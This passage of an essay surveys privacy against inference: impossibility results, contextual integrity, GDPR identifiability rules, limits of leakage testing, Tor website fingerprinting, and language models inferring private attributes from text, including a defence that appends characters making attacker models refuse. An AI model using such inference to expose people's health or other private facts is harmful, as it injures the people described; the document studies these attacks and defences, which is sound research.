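*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) puts the example in logical form. The remark about Gross becomes "if the output is o, then φ is true", where φ is the private fact. To infer φ, a reader needs both the remark and the knowledge that the output is o. The only exception is a reader who already knew that φ is true for every other output. That reader can infer φ from the remark alone, because it covers the one remaining case.

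### Turning a useful answer into a key

The general proof is built on the one-time pad. Suppose y is 1 if Alice has a certain illness and 0 if she doesn't. A statistical office is about to publish the number of households in her town. Let w be 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even, and suppose that nobody can predict which. Someone who has seen all the data gives the observer a hint,

z = y ⊕ w.

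The hint is either "Alice is ill if the number is odd, and otherwise healthy" or the reverse. The observer learns nothing about y from the hint before publication, because w hides y just as the coin toss hid the sender's message. After publication, the observer can compute z ⊕ w, which equals y.

Real statistics are not fair coin tosses, since analysts can often guess roughly what a table will contain. Dwork and Naor therefore proceed as follows:

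1. They write what an analyst learns from the release as a list of bits, w, which answer questions about the data.
2. They assume that w is hard to guess beforehand. Their measure is *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value.
3. An imagined helper who can see the database picks a secret y that is ℓ bits long.
4. The helper chooses a random number s and uses it to condense w into ℓ bits, r, that behave almost like fair coin tosses. The function that does this is called an extractor.
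5. The helper gives the observer the hint (s, y ⊕ r).
6. The observer reads w from the release, computes r from w and s, and recovers y.

An observer who has the hint but not the release holds an encrypted message without the key. For a 10-bit secret and an extractor whose output is within 1/1,024 of perfectly random, the proof needs 50 bits of min-entropy, so nobody may be able to guess the published answers with a probability above 1 in 2⁵⁰. The release then raises the observer's chance of naming the secret by at least

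1 − (γ + μ + 1/1,024 + 1/1,024).

Here γ is the probability that the database contains no such secret, and μ is the largest chance anyone has of finding one from the release without a hint. If both are 1%, the rise is at least 0.978.

Adding noise to the answers does not necessarily help. The helper can't tell exactly which noisy answers the observer will see, so Dwork and Naor switch to a *fuzzy* extractor, which uses an error-correcting code to produce the same r from any answers close enough to the true ones. A differentially private release can be accurate enough for this to work. The office also can't rely on the observer's lack of computing power, because the attack takes little computation once the helper has found a secret.

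The result doesn't apply to encryption because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. An honest user of a database has no such advantage over the observer, and anything useful the user learns from the database can serve as a key for the observer.

*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out that the impossibility holds even with a single prior that everybody knows, because the hint alone is enough to cause it. Assuming an observer with modest and well-understood beliefs therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

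Dwork and Naor admit that their observer is "arguably contrived". A helper who knew Alice's diagnosis and wanted to betray her could just reveal it, without needing a statistical office. The proof shows that a useful release can't come with a guarantee against all such hints, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) uses a more familiar observer, who knows every record except one and how the office produces its figures. If the office publishes an exact total, she can subtract the records she knows to find the missing one. Differential privacy was designed to limit this attack, so an argument based only on this observer would establish much less about differentially private releases than Dwork and Naor's does.

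### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion without a helper, replacing the hint with the observer's beliefs about how the data arose. A useful release must let readers tell at least some possible databases apart. Suppose Bob is ill in one such database and well in the other, and a reader is sure that the real database is one of the two and thinks them equally likely. The release raises her chance of guessing Bob's health correctly from 1/2 to almost 1.

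For example, she might believe that either 2,000 people in a town of 10,000 have the illness and Bob is one of them, or 1,000 have it and Bob doesn't. The office publishes the count with random noise of about twenty people either way. That is enough to hide whether any one person is in the count, but not a difference of 1,000.

Her beliefs are odd, but the shared house described earlier, where either everybody or nobody had caught an infection, is a realistic case of the same kind. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that no useful release can be private under every assumption about the data, so anyone who promises privacy has to say which assumptions the promise relies on.

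Not everyone accepts that this applies to differential privacy. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) describes two schools of thought. One holds that the definition needs no assumptions about how people's records are related, and the other that such assumptions are necessary or already implicit. The paper traces the first to the coin-tossing survey Warner introduced in 1965 and the second to Dalenius. The schools disagree partly because the first wants to limit how much Alice's record affects the output, which requires no assumption about her neighbours. The second wants to limit what a reader ends up believing about her, which does require one.

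### A larger library

A language model gets its hints from training. "People who wait for hook turns are probably in Melbourne" has the same form as the remark about Terry Gross, except that it is only probably true and applies to many people.

Suppose Paula's assistant has become more careful and asks only whether the room has a refrigerator. One guest in a hundred uses insulin. Of those guests, 30% ask for a refrigerator, and of the others 1% do. A coordinator who has never noticed this pattern still gives Paula a probability of 1%. A reader who knows it arrives at

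(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.23.

Suppose a second reader also knows that guests who use insulin are three times as likely as others to ask exactly when dinner is served, and that Paula has asked. If the two requests are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to about 48%. Neither reader has private information about Paula, but the second knows more about hotel guests. A more capable model may have learned thousands of such patterns, so switching to one can have the same effect as giving the observer a larger library.

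Background knowledge is hard to specify in a certificate. A statistical office can assume that readers have the electoral roll and the telephone directory, and test its tables against both, but nobody can list everything a language model has learned. Public knowledge also keeps growing after a release, so a medical discovery next year could make a shopping list that is harmless today revealing.

In one respect, though, models are less dangerous than the impossibility result suggests. Whether a town has an odd or even number of households has nothing to do with Alice's health, and only the helper's hint connects them. A model can't learn that connection from other towns, because there is no pattern to find. It can learn to exploit only real regularities and connections that someone has told it about.

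### Conclusions drawn from other people's data

If no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard, someone has to decide which inferences to forbid. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argue that learning something about a person from general facts should not count as a breach. Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is raised, because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer. Scientists established the link before he was born, and they did not violate his privacy by doing so. The group writes that to think otherwise is to "define science to be a privacy attack".

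Bun and colleagues were replying to a working paper by Kenny and others about the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau had protected with differential privacy. Kenny and his colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answered that differential privacy is supposed to allow such predictions, because they are about a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and change if a person moves or takes a new name. They did object to tables that expose what individuals wrote on their forms, and said that the Bureau's earlier protection was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

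Their position has the practical advantage of supplying a test. If the reader would have reached the same conclusion about Alice without her record, publishing statistics that include her record did her no wrong. Dalenius's comparison of what a reader knows before and after the release can't make this distinction. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* notes, Dalenius's comparison counts even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a violation.

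General facts are harder to separate from personal ones when groups are small. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a method that guesses that each person belongs to the largest racial or ethnic group in their census block. The guess was right about 75% of the time overall and more than 90% of the time in blocks with fewer than 50 people. The paper calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends people to know the majority group of each block. But in a block with one resident, an exact statement of the majority group reveals that resident's race or ethnicity.

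Other scholars start from what happens to the person. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law gives people much weaker rights over conclusions that companies draw about them than over data they supplied themselves. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that control over their own data doesn't protect people from models built on other people's data. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover Mr S because a model trained on strangers' records predicts that he has cancer. He is no better off than if a clerk had leaked his medical file. He may be worse off if the prediction is wrong, since he has no false entry in a file to correct. He also couldn't have prevented the refusal by keeping his own records private.

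A defender of the first view can reply that the insurer caused the harm, so lawmakers should restrict the insurer, not the medical study. Without the study, Mr S wouldn't know that he ought to stop smoking. Wachter and Mittelstadt's own remedy is largely consistent with this. For high-risk inferences, they would make a company explain why the data is an acceptable basis, why the conclusion is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable, and let the person challenge the result.

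This reply is convincing when the reader is a company that a regulator can find, but much less so when the text is a Reddit comment or an email that may end up anywhere. No rule about use will restrain an anonymous reader, so the writer's only protection is to leave the clue out.

The guess about Paula's insulin would be a breach on either view, because Huang and colleagues' control showed that it depended on her own diabetes records. The two views differ if the reply contains only her surname and home town and the reader infers her religion from them. The reader could make the same inference if every note about her religion were deleted, so by Bun and colleagues' test the boundary around those notes has held, although Paula may suffer as much as if the assistant had quoted them.

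### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum judges such cases by the setting. In her theory of contextual integrity, which she presented in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), privacy is a matter of whether information flows in ways that suit the context. Five parameters describe a flow:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
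- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or because a law requires it

Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. When Paula tells her doctor in confidence that she has diabetes, the flow is acceptable. If the doctor then tells Paula's employer, the recipient and the terms are different, and most people would object.

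The theory fits a message that states the diagnosis, but it is less clear how it applies to a conclusion the recipient draws himself. When the assistant asks for a refrigerator, the subject is Paula, the sender is the assistant, the recipient is the coordinator and the type of information is a requirement for the room. The coordinator then concludes that Paula has diabetes. That conclusion is also information about Paula, and the coordinator now holds it, but nobody sent it to him.

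If we say that only the request flowed, then a company could collect only innocuous facts, each on proper terms, and infer its customers' illnesses internally without violating any norm. The theory would then not cover attribute inference.

One could instead count everything the recipient can infer as part of the flow, as Huang and colleagues in effect do. The type of information then depends on who is reading. A tired coordinator who is asked about a refrigerator learns of a room requirement, while a good predictor can infer a probable diagnosis from the same question. The theory already takes the recipient into account, but this approach means the sender can't judge a flow without knowing how capable the recipient is.

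A compromise is to treat the conclusion as new information the coordinator has produced, and to apply the norms to what he does with it. He may use it to find Paula a suitable room, but he shouldn't mention it to her employer. This works well for people with recognised roles and duties, but it offers little protection when the reader has no role in the context, like someone who comes across the email years later.

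### The observer in European law

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. Recital 26 of its preamble sets out the test for whether someone is identifiable. As the law firm Slaughter and May summarises it, one must consider all the means "reasonably likely" to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and the state of technology. This test is an observer model, and judges and regulators have supplied its details.

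The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that whether data count as personal can depend on who holds them. The SRB, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultants Deloitte, replacing names with codes that the SRB could match to people. The court held that coded data are not automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to match the codes. But it held that the SRB still had to tell shareholders and creditors who would receive their comments, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify the people concerned.

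The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, turned this into a procedure in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026. The procedure is to check whether each party to whom the data should be anonymous could single out a person and treat her differently. The chance of this must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

Several of the rules push towards a strong observer:

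- **Skill.** A press release goes to journalists, including investigative ones. In *OC v Commission*, the court therefore considered whether readers with better research skills than an average person could identify its subject.
- **Hired help.** If a business partner can't carry out a certain technique but could easily pay someone who can, the technique counts as one of the partner's own means.
- **Inference.** The means to consider range from reading a document or searching the web to very complex analyses and inferences.
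- **Motive.** The regulators warn against assuming that nobody would bother, since motives are hard to prove and can change.
- **Future technology.** The assessment must include technological developments that are reasonably foreseeable.

Means of identifying a person don't count if they would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids them and the observer is likely to obey it. The first exception is becoming less useful, because agents like Lermen and colleagues' can search for a person's identity cheaply, and anyone with a credit card can hire a capable model in the sense of the second rule above.

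The regulators also say that re-identification typically becomes more likely over time, and that if the chance is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and whoever processes them is responsible for that. They recommend reassessing the risk periodically. Under the guidelines, a dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it, however low the average chance is.

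An organisation that doesn't want to model each recipient can use the EDPB's simplified approach, which ignores differences between observers. This may lead the organisation to treat some data as personal even when a particular recipient couldn't identify anyone, but it gives more confidence that the data are anonymous. Under either approach, the data pass if they meet three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to a record elsewhere, or draw a "specific and meaningful inference" from it, as the newsletter digidata summarises the last criterion in *Anonymisation After SRB*. The law firm SKW Schwarz adds that this criterion covers inferences that combine the data with other reasonably available information. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

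### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The hotel knows who Paula is, so her data are already personal. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, so the question is whether a request for a refrigerator counts as information about her health.

In 2022 the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing data which could indirectly reveal a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could often infer sexual orientation. The ruling brings European law closer to Wachter and Mittelstadt than to Bun and colleagues, at least for information about a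 named person, because the protection applies even if nobody has stated the sensitive fact.

In the Lithuanian case, any adult who read a man's name beside his husband's could infer his sexual orientation. The ruling establishes that revealing sensitive information indirectly counts, but it doesn't specify how capable a reader courts should assume. It becomes harder to apply as that reader becomes more capable. If a model can estimate someone's health from her shopping, or her politics from the pages she likes, a court that assumed such a reader might have to treat almost everything about her as sensitive. Assuming an ordinary reader, however, would leave out inferences that companies can already make.

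### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, citing the SRB judgment, the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data that would make the definition depend on the observer. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording in a paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a compromise draft dated 20 February 2026 removed the new paragraph.

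The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the existing definition would stay, and a new Article 25a would clarify when coded data are personal. The same data could be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient without the means to identify anyone, as in the SRB judgment.

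Critics think that the new article would in effect change the definition. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that noyb, the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects that user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data counted. The EDPB's draft, however, treats an advertising firm's codes for website visitors as personal data even when the firm has no names, because the firm uses the codes to tell people apart and show them different adverts. Whether that reading would survive depends on the article's final wording.

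None of this is law yet. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November 2026, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its position. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 definition and the court's rulings on it remain in force.

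## Testing against the best available predictor

The standard in European law depends on what readers are reasonably likely to be able to do, and an organisation that wants to release free text usually cannot prove anything about that. It can instead give the text to the strongest predictor it can get, ask for the secret, and release the text if the predictor fails. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes this as a weaker but more practical idea of privacy, in which an adversary with background knowledge tries to infer sensitive facts from the released text. The test is easy to run and catches real leaks, such as the replies from which GPT-5.6 Luna guessed Paula's diabetes, but a pass proves much less than a fail.

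### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a secret is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a predictor that reads the output is right in 75% of a large number of new cases. By the calculation used for the conference reviews, the output must supply at least 0.19 bits about the secret on average. A better predictor may raise this minimum, but no later discovery can lower it.

A failed attack shows only that one predictor failed. An upper limit on the leakage would require every other possible predictor to fail too, and no collection of examples can establish that without further assumptions. Suppose someone tosses a coin for every possible 100-word text and marks each text 0 or 1. One machine prints a random text regardless of its secret bit. Another prints a random text from those whose mark matches its secret bit. The first machine leaks nothing, while the second leaks the whole bit to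 anyone who has the list of marks. A tester without the list, who sees a million texts and the secret behind each, cannot tell which machine produced them unless some text appears twice, which won't happen with about 10^470 possible texts.

Nobody could store such a list, but cryptographers can get much the same effect with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Suppose a system sends 1,000 fair coin tosses when the secret is "no". When the secret is "yes", it picks a random 128-bit seed and sends the 1,000 bits that the generator makes from it. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so real coin tosses will almost never match one of them. A reader with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always be right. The output therefore leaks nearly all of the one-bit secret. But if the generator is secure,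 no test that finishes in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing, so every feasible test would pass this system along with one that leaks nothing.

Ordinary writing isn't encrypted, so if a strong predictor finds nothing, that is some evidence that there is nothing easy to find. The evidence is better if the tester also planted clues of the same kind in other texts and the predictor found them. Even that can mislead, because the ophthalmologists were good at finding many things in eye photographs and still missed the patients' sex.

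Examples also limit how large a leak a tester can certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N examples and reports a minimum for the mutual information. They required the reported minimum to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever process produced the data. They proved that if N is at least 50, such a method will report no more than

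2 ln N + 5

in at least 96% of cases. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A million examples can therefore support a guarantee of about 47 bits at most. Doubling the number of examples adds only 2 bits, so a guarantee of 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 examples.

The limit exists because it is hard to prove from examples that something is very unpredictable. If a thousand draws from a box all give different numbers, the box may hold a few million numbers or vastly more. McAllester and Stratos use this to construct a much more predictable process whose examples look the same as the original's.

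An upper limit on leakage faces the same difficulty, because it requires proof that readers remain uncertain about the secret after seeing the output. McAllester and Stratos note that nobody can rule out "superintelligent models" that predict far better than current ones. They add that lower limits on uncertainty would amount to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence".

They also suggest estimating large amounts of mutual information, without a guarantee, by comparing the losses of two trained predictors. One could estimate Critch's exfiltration the same way. For pairs of English and German sentences, seeing the translation lowered the loss by 54.7 bits. When they paired the sentences at random, the same method gave −2.6 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The estimate is useful, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

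### Guessing the website from encrypted traffic

The Tor network hides which websites people visit by passing their encrypted traffic through several relays. Someone on the same wireless network as a Tor user can't read the traffic, but she can count the packets and see which way each one travels. In *website fingerprinting*, she visits a list of sites through Tor herself, records the traffic, and trains a classifier to recognise each site.

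*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first attempt to identify websites from Tor traffic was right for only 3% of visits to 775 sites. The attempt relied on packet sizes, which vary little on Tor because it sends data in units of equal size. In 2011, other researchers reached 55% accuracy on the same data with different measurements, and later attacks reached about 90%.

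Designers responded by adding dummy packets and delays. BuFLO sends packets at a constant rate, which hides most patterns but more than triples the traffic. WTF-PAD adds less traffic because it sends dummy packets only to fill unusual gaps. Walkie-Talkie pads the traffic of two sites until they look the same. In tests, WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie had reduced the accuracy of the best attacks to below 30%, and Tor's developers were interested in using padding like WTF-PAD's.

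Sirinam and colleagues then recorded 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites and trained a convolutional network, a type of model common in image recognition. It identified the site in 98.3% of visits without a defence and 90.7% of visits with WTF-PAD. They explain that WTF-PAD disrupts patterns at random and leaves some intact, and that the network can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs in the visit.

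A better classifier accounted for only part of the change. An older attack, k-FP, scored 69% against WTF-PAD in the same experiment, although its designers had measured 30% against their own version of the padding. Sirinam and colleagues think the larger number of recorded visits helped. If so, the earlier tests had underestimated even the attacks that already existed.

The 90.7% figure also comes from a test in which the user visited only those 95 sites. In a harder test, users could also visit 20,000 sites that the attacker had never recorded, and the attacker had to detect visits to the 95. Against WTF-PAD, the network detected 68% of these visits, and 96% of its detections were correct. Both tests used only home pages and assumed that the attacker could separate one visit from the user's other traffic.

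Walkie-Talkie did much better, limiting the network's accuracy to 49.7%. Its designers had calculated that an attacker who used the main features of the traffic could not exceed 50%, because each visit looks like a visit to either of two sites. The correct site was among the network's top two guesses 98.4% of the time, so the network almost always identified the pair but chose between the two sites about as well as chance. When each visit used a randomly chosen partner instead of a fixed one, accuracy rose to 87.2%. The protection came from the fixed pairs, which made the outputs for two secrets the same. An attacker who knows that the user reads only one of the two sites' languages can still choose between them.

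Published figures for the same defence can also differ widely. *p-FP* (2017) reports that neural classifiers reached 46% to 53% accuracy against BuFLO, but every attack that Sirinam and colleagues tried against it on their own data stayed below 17%.

Researchers kept improving the attacks. *Tik-Tok* (2019) studied what packet timing could add, since Sirinam and colleagues' network had used only packet direction. In 2023 Meng Shen and others reported that their Robust Fingerprinting attack beat earlier ones against a range of defences. Results were less alarming when Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso tested attacks on the traffic of actual Tor users in 2022. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacks monitored five sites, but below 80% when they monitored 25.

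### A minimum error for every classifier

Cherubin had proposed a partial remedy in *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017). A tester can estimate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the same measurements as the latest attack, instead of reporting how well that attack does. His method uses a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart about the *nearest-neighbour rule*, which copies the label of the recorded example most similar to the new one.

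Suppose a visit has measurements that come from site A with probability 0.8 and from site B with probability 0.2. The best possible classifier says A and is wrong with probability 0.2. With unlimited recorded visits, the nearest neighbour has practically the same measurements, so its label is also A with probability 0.8. The rule is wrong when the two labels differ, which has probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

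In general, if the best classifier's error for a visit is r, the nearest-neighbour rule's error is 2r(1 − r). Different visits have different values of r. Because the curve 2r(1 − r) bends downwards, averaging over visits gives

E ≤ 2R(1 − R),

where E is the rule's overall error and R is the best classifier's. Solving for R gives

R ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2E)) / 2.

If E is 0.32, the square root is 0.6 and R is at least 0.20. No classifier that uses these measurements can be right more than 80% of the time. R also can't exceed 0.32, because the nearest-neighbour rule is itself a classifier.

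This seems to set the upper limit on an attacker's success that a failed attack could not, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that the number of examples is unlimited. With too few, the nearest recorded visit may be quite different from the new one, so the measured error is too high and the defence looks safer than it is. The pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. With any feasible number of examples, the rule would be wrong half the time, and the formula would give a minimum error of 0.5 when the true minimum is almost zero.

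The second condition is that the attacker uses the same measurements, or *features*, as the tester. If the tester records only the first of the two published bits whose combination gives the secret, the rule is wrong half the time, even with unlimited examples. The resulting limit is correct for someone who sees only that bit, but anyone who sees both can work out the secret.

Sirinam and colleagues' results show how far off such a limit can be. Their comparison included a nearest-neighbour attack based on hand-chosen features, which identified 16% of visits protected by WTF-PAD. Cover and Hart's formula for 95 sites converts that 84% error rate into a minimum error of about 60% for any classifier. The convolutional network, which read the packet sequence directly, had an error rate of 9.3%. The comparison is loose because the attack was more elaborate than the plain nearest-neighbour rule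 to which the formula applies.

Free text makes both conditions harder to meet. A tester can use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and look for neighbours among the lists, but the limit then applies only to readers who use the same lists.

### Rewriting until the guess fails

A predictor that attacks a text can also help to repair it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, propose a method called adversarial anonymisation, which *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls the prevailing approach:

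1. One model acts as the attacker. It guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasons.
2. Another model receives the guesses and reasons, and rewrites the parts of the text that supplied the clues.
3. The attacker tries again with only the new text. The rounds continue until it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.

In one example, an invented school principal praises Belgian beer and uses "yebo", the Zulu word for "yes". A commercial Microsoft Azure tool blanked out "Belgian" but left "yebo", and GPT-4 still guessed South Africa. Adversarial anonymisation replaced "yebo" with "indeed", and GPT-4's guesses became the United States, Canada and Australia.

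On 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original text and 66.3% after the Azure tool had processed it. After five rounds of adversarial anonymisation, with GPT-4 as both attacker and anonymiser, it inferred 41.6%. Anonymisation was about ten points worse when GPT-4 rewrote the text without the attacker's feedback. Broad facts were harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the country in 46.1% of cases and the city in 1.3%.

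GPT-4 had helped rewrite the texts and also did the final check for leakage, so Staab and colleagues repeated that check with other models. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model clearly underestimated the leakage. Claude 3 Opus and a larger Llama model agreed with GPT-4 for four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated its success by about 4%. None of these models was much stronger than GPT-4, and Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not guarantee anonymity against a more capable adversary.

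*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports a test with stronger readers. Yan, Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 525 synthetic texts with both Staab and colleagues' method and their own, TRACE. TRACE also tells the rewriting model which words contribute most to the guess. The table shows how often three models then inferred the right attribute.

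| Attacker | Original text | Staab and colleagues' method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 39.1% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 37.7% | 33.9% |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on the original texts, but Gemini recovered seven points more from the texts that TRACE had rewritten. This suggests that some of the rewriting hid clues from GPT-3.5 without removing them. The gap almost disappeared with Staab and colleagues' method, and Gemini had no advantage when TRACE used GPT-4o for the rewriting. On another dataset, Gemini led by about ten points both before and after TRACE's rewriting. A stronger attacker therefore usually finds more, but not always because it can use clues that the rewriting hid from a weaker one.

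In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to rewrite texts, with a reward that depended on how well a fixed attacker could guess attributes from them. When the reward penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough to make that attacker guess wrong. GLM-5, a stronger model, then inferred 43.0% of the attributes in a set of difficult texts, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. Part of the difference may be because the model trained with the second reward also changed the texts more. Still, the result fits what Xu and colleagues found when they trained data representations against one family of neural networks and attacked them with another.

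Stronger protection preserves less of a text's meaning. On the difficult texts, GLM-5 inferred 78.1% of attributes from the originals and 46.5% from Gemini 2.5 Flash's rewrites. GRASP lowered this to 33.2% at its most private setting, but its rewrites scored 0.36 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.72 for Gemini's and 1 for the originals. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also had to forbid very short rewrites in training, because the model had learned to produce almost empty texts, which reveal nothing. GRASP runs on the user's own computer, so she doesn't have to send her private text to a company to protect it.

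Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, present IntentAnony, a method meant to reduce that drawback by keeping the details a writer needs to make her point. It lowered an attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3% on Reddit texts and from 60.7% to 41.0% on synthetic ones. Staab and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on the synthetic texts further, to 33.4%, but changed the texts more. Shen and colleagues say that they offer no worst-case guarantee and that future models may use different clues.

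A defence can also pass the test without hiding anything. Yan and colleagues' second technique, RPS, leaves the writer's text unchanged and adds a string of characters that makes a model refuse to answer. On the 525 synthetic texts, it cut the accuracy of four open models from around 50% or more to below 7%. The low accuracy reflects the models' refusals and is almost no evidence of what the text reveals. Anyone can delete the added characters, and a human reader can ignore them.

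None of these studies used an attacker as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or the other models that Desai and colleagues tried on the conference reviews. The remaining accuracies of 33% to 47% are therefore lower bounds, even for today's attackers.

### How long the result must last

Nobody can take back a text after strangers have copied it, so the test has to cover everyone who might read it while the secret still matters. That period is a few days for the time of Paula's Friday meeting and probably the rest of her life for her diabetes.

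Cryptographers face the same problem with quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them when such a machine exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, summed up the danger in an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to safer encryption, and z the years until someone can break the present kind. There is a problem if

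x + y > z.

Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch will take 5, and a suitable quantum computer is 12 years away. The bank will send its last vulnerable message in year 5, and that message must stay secret until year 15. An eavesdropper can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for three years. The bank has to start switching before the machine exists, and it can prevent the exposure by finishing in under two years.

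For released text, y becomes how long a system keeps producing outputs of the present kind, and z how long it takes until a reader can infer the secret from them. Suppose a clinic's assistant writes emails that could reveal illnesses patients want to hide for 30 years, and the clinic will replace the assistant in 2 years. If readers become able to infer the illnesses in 10 years, the emails sent today will be exposed for 20 years and the last ones for 22. Replacing the assistant tomorrow would protect future patients, but the emails already sent would still be exposed.

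The clinic also has much less information than the bank for estimating z. Peter Shor published the quantum method for breaking RSA in 1994, so engineers can calculate roughly how large a quantum computer the method needs for a key of a given length and compare that with the machines they can build. Their estimates still vary widely, and a new method can overturn them, as Castryck and Decru's did for SIKE. But for many ciphers the designer can at least delay a break by using a longer key. If trying every key is the best attack and computers double in speed every two years, each extra bit delays the break by two years.

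Nobody can calculate how much computation it takes to infer an illness from an emailed request for a refrigerator, because an email has nothing comparable to the length of an encryption key. The amount depends on which patterns a future model has learned, what other texts by the same person it has been given, and what medical researchers discover. A tester could give successive models the same old emails and plot their success, but the average trend may miss the one email whose clue only the next model will recognise. The pace of improvement is also hard to predict, as shown by the jump between Anthropic's two models on the Reddit comments studied by Desai and colleagues.

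Some information becomes harder to infer as time passes. Sirinam and colleagues cite studies in which website fingerprinting became much less accurate after 10 to 14 days, because websites change and the attacker's recordings go out of date. Someone who stored a Tor user's traffic in 2018 would need recordings of the same websites from about the same time to work out which ones the user visited. Most of the general knowledge that lets a reader connect insulin with a refrigerator doesn't go out of date in this way.
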